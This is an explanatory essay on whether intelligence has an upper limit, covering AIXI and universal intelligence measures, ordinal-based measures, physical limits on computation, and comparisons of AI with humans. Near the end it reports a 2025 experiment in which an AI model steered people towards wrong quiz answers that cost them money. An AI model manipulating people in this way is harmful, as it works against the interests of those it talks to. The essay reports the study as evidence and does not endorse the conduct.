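AIXI has the highest score almost by definition. The score is the reward an agent can expect if its environment is drawn according to the weights, and AIXI always chooses the actions that maximise this expectation. But no computer can run AIXI, because doing so would require knowing the complexity of every environment. Even with that knowledge, the calculations would take far too long to carry out.

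Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that computer programs can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's perfect score as we like, though the proof doesn't help anyone build such a program. They use a version of the measure in which later rewards count less. A program could store a table of what AIXI would do in every situation during the first 100 rounds and then do anything, because the remaining rewards would hardly matter. Even if each round had only two possible outcomes, the table would need about 10³⁰ entries, and there is no general method for working them out.

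The scores also have a minimum, which belongs to an agent that tries to earn as little reward as possible. Leike and Hutter describe this agent as AIXI's twin sister. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments always give full reward and others never give any.

### How far below the maximum are humans?

Nobody knows where humans stand on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

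Hutter considers two possibilities. If people are far below AIXI, machines could improve so much that people would experience it as an explosion of intelligence, despite the upper limit. If people are already close to AIXI, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible. Once machines reached the limit, they could differ only in speed and available information. People could then record a society of such machines and follow it in slow motion.

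Hutter doubts that people are close to the limit but does not rule it out. Some behaviour that once seemed irrational turned out to be sensible for the right goal, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they appear. But humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and Hutter sees no good reason for the series to end near humans. This argument makes it plausible that something could rank above people, but gives little indication of how far above.

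A high score would not be very reassuring either, because of how the environments are weighted. Agent A in the table gets more than 99 per cent of the highest possible score while failing completely in one of the two environments. People could similarly score close to the maximum and still fail at a vast number of complex problems that a better agent could solve.

### A test for people and a simple program

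In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), researchers in Spain and Australia, gave a simplified universal test to a program and 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every move.

The test had seven exercises on boards of three to nine cells, with random connections between the cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved around each board in a fixed, repeating sequence. The player gained reward by landing on the same cell as Good and lost reward by landing on the same cell as Evil. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and had to work out which figure was which. Each exercise lasted 20 to 80 moves, and the whole test had 350. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random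 would average 0.

The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, and the reported statistics imply that any true lead people had on this test was probably no more than about 0.05. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, so the measure of complexity worked in that respect.

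Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded from the similar averages that the test could not be measuring the real difference between Q-learning and university researchers. They compared the result with the 2003 program that did well on IQ tests. In both cases, a test that might be useful for people or machines separately failed to place them on a common scale.

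Part of the problem was how the researchers ran the experiment. They had tuned the program's two settings beforehand by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, adds that most participants did not understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through. Some found the coloured cells distracting. The researchers had tried hard to make the display neutral, but these contextual variables remained.

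The exercises were also short. In an eight-cell environment described in the thesis, Q-learning averaged about 0.63 over 10,000 moves, and a fixed rule that moved to Good's cell whenever it was within reach averaged about 0.5. So the people and the program in the main experiment were probably both far from the best possible play. More time might not have favoured people, though, because Q-learning also needs many moves to learn.

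Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the choice of environments was the main problem. Giving simple environments more weight produces mostly short, repetitive patterns. Good and Evil did not react to the player, no exercise required cooperation, and little that a person learned in one exercise helped in the next. People are good at building on earlier knowledge and dealing with others, but the test gave them almost no chance to do either.

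This reasoning is awkward because, if researchers reject any test that fails to rank people above a simple program, the ranking comes from their prior beliefs as much as from the formula. Rejecting a test this way is reasonable in clear cases, just as anyone would reject a thermometer that showed ice as hotter than boiling water. A test has to get the clear cases right before researchers can use it to settle doubtful ones, such as whether a raven is more intelligent than a monkey.

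Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language and used each as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments get more weight. In tests of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order, from an agent that acted at random, through several versions of Q-learning, to a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter tests, the AIXI approximation lost some of its advantage because it learned slowly.

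No people took this test, but Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found many of those produced by programs of about 30 symbols "quite incomprehensible". They suspected that people had done no better than Q-learning in the earlier experiment because that experiment's simple random patterns suited algorithms.

### The ranking depends on the reference machine

Changing the "reference machine" that runs the programs, loosely the programming language, shifts Kolmogorov complexity by a limited number of bits. This hardly matters for long strings, but it can greatly change a universal intelligence score, because each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight.

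Suppose that on another machine the first environment in the table has a complexity of 10 bits and the second a complexity of 3. Agent A's score falls from 0.125 to 0.001 and B's rises from 0.113 to 0.126, which reverses their ranking. This results from a change of seven bits, which would be trivial in the description of a long book.

Leike and Hutter gave an extreme example of this effect. An environment with 99.9 per cent of the total weight gives full reward forever if the agent's first action is correct, and no reward ever if it is wrong. An agent that happens to choose correctly scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. The environment can be designed so that AIXI, built for a different reference machine, makes the wrong choice.

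They also constructed machines that make AIXI itself behave badly. For any simple policy, such as doing nothing, there is a machine that gives about half the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. If the threshold in the construction is 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to losing all future reward if it departs from the policy, so it keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 in reward from doing so.

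Experience cannot correct this belief, because an agent that never disobeys cannot tell the threatening environment from a normal one. Such an AIXI could guess only a third of the digits in a sequence correctly, while tossing a coin would get half right. The choice of machine can put AIXI arbitrarily close to the bottom of the original scale, or put any computable policy, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the top of a new one.

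Legg and Veness considered such machines unnatural, and the order of their agents stayed much the same when they made small changes to their own machine. They add that very powerful agents would do well on any machine if they could train on sample environments before the test. But it is hard to say exactly what makes a machine unnatural. One could call a machine natural if programs for a standard machine need only a few extra bits to run on it, but with a threshold of 0.01, the machine in Leike and Hutter's example needs no more than seven extra bits. A stricter rule could also limit the extra bits needed to translate in the other direction, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

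Another option is to change the agent. AIXI goes wrong because it explores too little, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Leike and Hutter warn that enough exploration to overcome any bias can require actions that the agent knows will probably lose it a lot of reward. Exploration also improves only the agent, and the scores still depend on the machine.

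Without the weights, only the partial order described earlier would remain. Leike and Hutter proved that over all computable environments, this order never ranks one agent above another. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment leads them to the point where they disagree and then rewards only one of them. Even AIXI does not outrank an agent that does nothing. Any ranking therefore depends on the weights, which are set by the choice of a universal Turing machine. That choice raises the same problem of arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel saw in choosing weights.

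### Bennett's case against pure software

Bennett, who argued for weak hypotheses over short ones, takes this objection further. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, and the same program can behave differently on different hardware. Bennett concludes that claims about the intelligence of software alone cannot be objective. For example, AIXI's place at the top holds only for a particular interpreter. He calls judging software alone "computational dualism", because it separates software from hardware much as Descartes separated mind from body.

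Bennett instead describes an intelligent system and its body as part of the environment. The body determines the vocabulary the system can use to form hypotheses. This leads to two limits. With a given body, a system does best by choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits what it has seen. A different body may make weaker correct hypotheses available, so a system reaches the highest limit only if it has both the best vocabulary for its tasks and the best rule for choosing hypotheses.

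In the earlier example with ten possible answers, suppose a body's vocabulary can express the hypothesis that allows seven of them but not the one that allows nine. The system then cannot raise its chance of success from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2, however clever it is.

These limits do not depend on an imaginary interpreter, which is an advantage over AIXI. But they inherit the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, so Bennett has replaced the choice of a reference machine with a different assumption about which tasks matter.

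### Levels without a top

A formal measure does not have to have a maximum. In 2011 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed measuring an agent by the hardest opponents it can beat. In each round of a game, the opponent chooses 0 or 1 and the agent tries to predict the choice. The agent beats an opponent if, after some point, it predicts every choice correctly.

Hibbard divides the opponents into levels by how much computing time they may use. Suppose opponents on level 1 may take 1,000 × *n* steps to make their *n*th choice, those on level 2 may take 1,000 × *n*² steps, and those on level 3 may take 1,000 × *n*³. Each level includes the opponents from the levels below it. An agent's score is the highest level on which it can beat every opponent. Hibbard's actual time limits are more technical, but they also grow faster and faster.

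The levels have no end. At each level, some program can beat all its opponents by using enough computing time to simulate them. But an opponent with more computing time than the agent can simulate the agent and choose the opposite of each prediction. Legg's theorem on prediction relies on the same trick. An agent whose computing time stays within one of the limits will therefore fail at a higher level.

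This corrects the universal measure's emphasis on easy environments, because success on level 1 cannot make up for failure on level 2. However, the score largely reflects how long a program can keep trying. A program that slowly tries every possible opponent can reach a high level even if it makes a billion mistakes first, while a quick learner with less computing time may score lower. The spacing of the levels also depends on the list of time limits, so the scores can rank programs but not measure how far apart they are.

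### Counting past infinity

Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, uses ordinal numbers, which continue the series 0, 1, 2 and so on past infinity. The first number after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1. (Despite the name, they are not the same thing as an ordinal scale.)

Alexander represents these numbers by computer programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all those whose programs it prints:

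| What the program prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The program for 0 | 1 |
| The program for 1 | 2 |
| The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on | ω · 2 |
| The programs for ω, ω · 2, ω · 3 and so on | ω² |

Adding 1 is routine, but getting from the finite numbers to ω requires noticing a pattern and writing one program that covers all of it. The step to ω² requires noticing a pattern among such patterns. Alexander conjectures that each step of this kind takes more intelligence than the ones before.

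The idealised agents in this theory only list true statements, have unlimited time, and know only things a computer could generate. An agent's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal larger than all those whose programs it knows to be valid. If it knows only the programs for 0, 1 and 2, its level is 3. An agent that also knew a program for 3 would have a higher level, and there is no highest level.

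If intelligence is measured with ordinals, a designer can build better and better agents forever while keeping each one less intelligent than itself. With ordinary numbers, if each agent scored at least one point more than the last, the series would eventually overtake the designer. With ordinals, the agents can have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the designer stays above them all at ω.

The measure's main weakness is that it scores what an agent knows, not how well it learns or acts. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts that a very large ordinal exists because a mathematics professor said so. This could raise the agent's level enormously without any creative step. A raven that knows nothing about ordinals would score zero, however well it solved other problems. Alexander accepts that intelligence probably cannot be reduced to one dimension, but defends the measure as a simplification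 like IQ.

Alexander also uses it to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Suppose a designer knows its creation's code and knows that everything the creation believes is true. The designer can then write a program that prints all the ordinal programs the creation knows. The designer can conclude that this new program stands for a larger ordinal than any of them, so the designer must have the higher level. If each machine in a series knows this much about the machine it designs, the levels fall with each new machine, and the series must end because ordinals can't keep falling forever.

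The proof is sound, but its assumptions rarely hold for real designers. People who train an AI system may have all its code without knowing that everything it believes is true. Alexander also notes that the argument doesn't apply to two designers who each keep half the code secret. More importantly, the theory counts everything that an agent could work out in unlimited time. A real designer could build a machine that finds in an hour what would take the designer a million years, and for most purposes that machine would be more intelligent than the designer.

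### Three different questions about a maximum

Whether intelligence has a maximum is a combination of three questions. The first is whether the numbers on the scale are bounded. They are bounded on the universal measure but not in Hibbard's and Alexander's systems. This is partly a matter of convention, because rescaling can turn a bounded score into an unbounded one, as it does with chess results.

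The second question is whether a best agent exists. A bound on the scores does not guarantee one. AIXI is the best agent on the universal measure if we allow agents that no computer can run. If we allow only computer programs, there is no best one, because their scores can come as close as we like to AIXI's without reaching it, just as the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 approaches 1.

The third question is whether real agents can keep improving. They could do so even on a bounded scale, since a program could be repeatedly replaced by a better one without reaching AIXI's score. An unbounded scale would not guarantee continued improvement, because a machine's memory limits which programs it can run. For example, there are only finitely many programs of up to a billion bits, so at least one of them must have the highest score on the universal measure. A machine that is running that program and has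 no room for a longer one can improve on this measure only by getting more memory. How long real agents can keep improving therefore depends on how much memory and computing power a physical machine can have.

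## The best possible computer: physical and computational limits

Brains and computers are made of matter, so physics limits how fast they can work and how much they can remember. These limits are measured in seconds, joules and bits, which have true zeros and mean the same thing for every machine. Limits on speed and memory are easier to calculate than a limit on intelligence, which is a different thing.

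### Why brains cannot simply shrink or grow

A brain could hold more neurons if the neurons were smaller. Neurons send impulses along thin fibres called axons, using ion channels, which are valves that let charged atoms through the membrane. Heat alone can open a channel. In a thick axon, one accidental opening has little effect because there are many other channels, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false impulse. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open, according to Scientific American.

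Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, modelled this effect in rodent and squid axons. An axon 0.2 micrometres wide, a typical width for some fibres in the cerebellum, produced about one false impulse per second. The timing of real impulses also drifted, and signals lost about a quarter of their information over two millimetres. Below a width of 0.1 micrometres or slightly less, false impulses became frequent enough to disrupt communication. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information* points out that very small parts of neurons may also lack room for the mitochondria needed to power their impulses.

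A larger brain has room for more neurons, but signals have further to travel. They take over 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling the speed takes an axon about four times as wide, which uses about four times the energy. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but already uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Simon Laughlin, who co-wrote the axon study, doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light, but expects diminishing returns from additional resources.

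These are limits on neurons. Evolution has to work with the parts it has, whereas engineers can start again with different ones.

### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a computer could run if it had a mass of one kilogram, a volume of one litre and no limits except the laws of physics. To perform an operation, such as changing a 0 to a 1, the computer has to move from one physical state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which is shorter when more energy is available:

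minimum time = πħ / 2*E*

*E* is the average energy in joules, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Turned upside down, the formula gives the maximum number of operations per second, 2*E* / πħ. The most energy a kilogram can supply is given by Einstein's *E* = *mc*², which comes to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The limit is therefore:

2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

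Dividing the energy among more components makes each one slower, so the total speed stays the same. Lloyd also estimated the computer's memory at about 10³¹ bits.

Nobody could use such a laptop. All its matter would have to turn into energy, so its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd's more relevant figure, for a kilogram of ordinary matter, is 10⁴⁰ operations per second. It assumes that each of the kilogram's roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei stores one bit and changes 10¹⁵ times per second.

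The larger figure is also less certain than it looks. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum system that can carry out any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. Energy alone therefore does not limit speed, and proving a speed limit would require further assumptions, such as a limit on how densely a computer can store information. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives limits lower than Lloyd's by a factor of about a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

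### The cost of erasing a bit

Computers also produce heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit has a minimum energy cost. The laws of physics do not let information simply vanish, so if a computer no longer holds a bit, the bit ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum cost is:

energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

*T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so at this limit it could erase 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits per second.

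Real brains probably do far less than Landauer's limit allows. Carlsmith (2020), in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ impulses cross the brain's synapses, the contact points between neurons, every second. Dividing the brain's whole energy budget among these impulses gives each one enough energy to erase at least 7 million bits at the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert also expects neurons to be far from the limit, because they use complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He puts silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude away from it.

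The limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards, which clears the intermediate results without erasing any information. Wolpert doubts that this helps, since anyone who wants to use the computer again has to erase what it has stored. But running backwards leaves only the old input and the answer to erase. Avoiding erasure matters for Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter, which would need 3 × 10¹⁹ watts if each of its 10⁴⁰ operations per second erased a bit at body temperature. That is more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

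### Why operations are not intelligence

By Lloyd's method of counting, two atomic nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator perform about 10,000 operations in 10⁻²⁵ seconds. That rate is far higher than any laptop's, but what a machine achieves also depends on which operations it performs, and the operations in the collision don't solve any problem that someone has set.

Chess shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. If the ultimate laptop played through one game per operation, it would need about 10⁶⁹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. But many games pass through the same positions, and there are only about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions. With enough memory, the laptop could evaluate each position once in well under a second, even at thousands of operations per position, but its 10³¹ bits are too few to store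 the results. Stockfish beats every human without using either method, because it ignores most lines of play. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that brute-force search fails in almost all realistic problems, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts the writer Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decently. He adds that a processor too slow to recognise live speech can do so once it is sped up. Both examples are sound but concern different cases, because speed helps only a program that would eventually find the answer. Nobody knows whether a dog's brain could eventually learn chess.

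For the same reason, no number of operations per second is equivalent to one human brain. Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second are more likely than not enough to do everything a brain can do, and that a need for more than 10²¹ is unlikely. Both estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. Carlsmith compares the estimate to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would be enough to build another one. That number may be higher than the minimum needed, and knowing it does not tell anyone how to build the bridge.

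### What faster hardware cannot change

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light |
| Real time | A trial on living patients takes as long as their bodies take to respond |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | No measurement is perfectly precise |
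| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps to solve |
| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution |

**Undecidable problems** are a logical limit. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No checking program can always answer correctly, for much the same reason that Legg's predictors could always be defeated. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Many individual cases are still easy. People have no general method either, so this limit doesn't make it any less likely that machines can surpass humans.

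**Exponential growth** in the number of combinations can make a problem too large for any computer to solve. Suppose a puzzle consists of yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. A computer that tries a trillion combinations per second can solve a puzzle with 39 choices in a second. The ultimate laptop is more than 10³⁸ times as fast, but in a second it can solve a puzzle with only 168 choices. A puzzle with 250 choices would take it about 10¹⁷ years.

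Few real puzzles are known to be this hard. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations from 2026 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle must grow exponentially with its size. If the hypothesis is false, such puzzles might be easier than most researchers had assumed, though not necessarily easy. Perfect play in a version of chess on ever larger boards, however, provably takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. But these results concern the worst cases, and a good approximate method can often do well on the cases that come up in practice. Walsh adds that approximate methods also have limits for some classes of problem.

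**Chaotic systems** are hard to predict because small errors grow rapidly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would add another ten days. A faster computer would not extend the forecast if the current one can already finish the calculation in time.

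**Experiments** supply facts that reasoning alone cannot, so even the optimal reasoner that Ord imagines would need them. Suppose a disease has a million possible causes, all equally likely, and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer. A researcher who tests one cause at a time will need about 500,000 experiments on average. One who tests half the remaining causes each time will need only about 20. Nineteen would not always be enough, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities. A superintelligence could save time by running the 20 experiments in parallel, or use existing data to rule out some causes, but if all million really are equally likely, it would still need about 20.

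In this example, intelligence brings an enormous gain by reducing 500,000 to 20, but almost no further gain is possible. Genewein and colleagues warn that we can rarely tell from such general limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

A ceiling is a level that no system can pass. Diminishing returns mean that each improvement is smaller than the last or takes more resources, which may or may not lead to a ceiling. In Walsh's example, a system repeatedly improves itself, but each gain is half the previous one, so it may never do more than double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms also shrink but whose sum grows without bound. The table starts both systems at level 1 and gives both a first gain of one half.

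| Number of improvements | Walsh's system | Yampolskiy's system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 14.39 |

After two improvements the systems are hard to tell apart, so a slowdown in progress is weak evidence of a ceiling. The absence of a ceiling may matter little in practice, though, since Yampolskiy's system, which has no ceiling, needs a million improvements to get from 1 to 14. Ord notes that in standard economic models of self-improving AI, diminishing returns alone cannot produce a ceiling, but only because these models use a simple type of equation, and more flexible equations easily produce one.

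Ord describes several points at which progress might stop. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, which only a perfect reasoner would reach. Below that is the most intelligence that the available resources allow. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would take a very long time. A particular technology may impose lower limits, because the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of its hardware. Training data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people cannot put into words. Finally, an AI might stall earlier because of some weakness in the system that started the process.

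A system stops improving at the first of these limits that it cannot get around. Several are temporary, since a new kind of chip or a new source of data would let progress resume. Ord concludes that a self-improving AI might level off well below perfect rationality, and that different AIs need not level off at the same point. A plateau in one line of AI models would therefore be weak evidence of how intelligent a machine could be.

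### How much room is there above humans?

Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a great deal. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to their book, they point out that transistors can switch billions of times per second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times per second. Even if the work of one neural impulse took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, completing a year of human thought in 53 minutes. It could also copy itself and share what each copy had learned, and its thinking might be better as well as faster.

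Based on this argument, machines can very likely far outpace people on tasks that need only thought. The argument is weaker for tasks that depend on the outside world. If a project takes a year of thinking and a year of waiting for experiments, thinking 10,000 times as fast cuts the total from two years to about one.

Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are at or near the limits of intelligence, or that the limits are far above us. Yampolskiy replies that they may be too far away to make a practical difference to how AI develops. Neither offers a measurement. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if groups of AIs count, because machines have advantages in speed, memory and copying that grow with computing power. This view has some support, since computers don't have the limits that axons do, and AI has found proofs for problems that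 mathematicians had failed to solve.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that how far AI can surpass people depends on the task. They accept that AI can far surpass people at games such as chess, but think people are already close to the limit of possible performance at tasks where much of the outcome depends on chance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says these predictions are already false or soon will be.

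Forecasting is the easier of the two to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses this measure to compare AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In 2025 the best AI model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the difference at 0.017 and projected that it would disappear around November 2026.

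It seems to have happened sooner. In July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were about level with the superforecasters, though not clearly ahead. The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters answered different questions and last took part in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the two-year gap in *Not So Fast*. Its survey, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, adds that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data may matter more than judgement. These are also not the geopolitical questions that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

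Other evidence is mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported expert-level results on ForecastBench, but *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* finds that tests of such claims have not been rigorous enough to rule out chance or leaked answers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, ordinary AI models on the forecasting site Metaculus were close to the combined forecast of all users by May 2026 but still well behind the professionals. That comparison left out systems built specially for forecasting. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at ForecastBench questions that come with a market price and found that no human or AI forecaster had beaten the price, after correcting for the number of forecasters tested.

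The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but parity does not show that people are near a ceiling, because a steadily improving system would also be level with people for a while before overtaking them. At a ceiling, forecasting scores would stop improving even as the systems got better at other things. The ceiling also depends on what a forecaster can find out. If an event has a 90 per cent chance given everything that anyone could know, the best possible average score is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²). If new data raised that chance to 99 per cent, the best possible score would fall to about 0.01.

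The prediction about persuasion looks weaker. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people earned money for correct answers in a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. An AI model was more persuasive than human partners who were paid for success, even when it steered people towards wrong answers that cost them money. However, the sums were small, and getting people to give up their savings would be much harder. The human partners were also not professional persuaders, so the result counts against a ceiling near ordinary human ability but not against one near the ability of the best human persuaders.

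The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a machine might think faster or remember more, but no explanation would be permanently beyond us, and people could use technology to increase their own speed and memory. Yampolskiy describes a related argument from computer science, that a person with unlimited time, pencils and paper can carry out any calculation a computer can, by following the program one step at a time.

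The pencil-and-paper argument proves less than Deutsch needs, because a person can carry out steps without understanding them. Someone could work through a program for translating Chinese without learning a word of the language. The argument also applies to any computer with enough memory, so it would rank a pocket device equal to the strongest AI. Deutsch's own claim rests on the ability to create explanations, which humans have used to understand atoms and distant stars that their ancestors never needed to think about. That record makes it plausible that human understanding has no fixed limit, but cannot prove it because the record is finite.

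Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory can be enormous. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to do 10¹⁵ operations, the number Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for one second of a brain's work.
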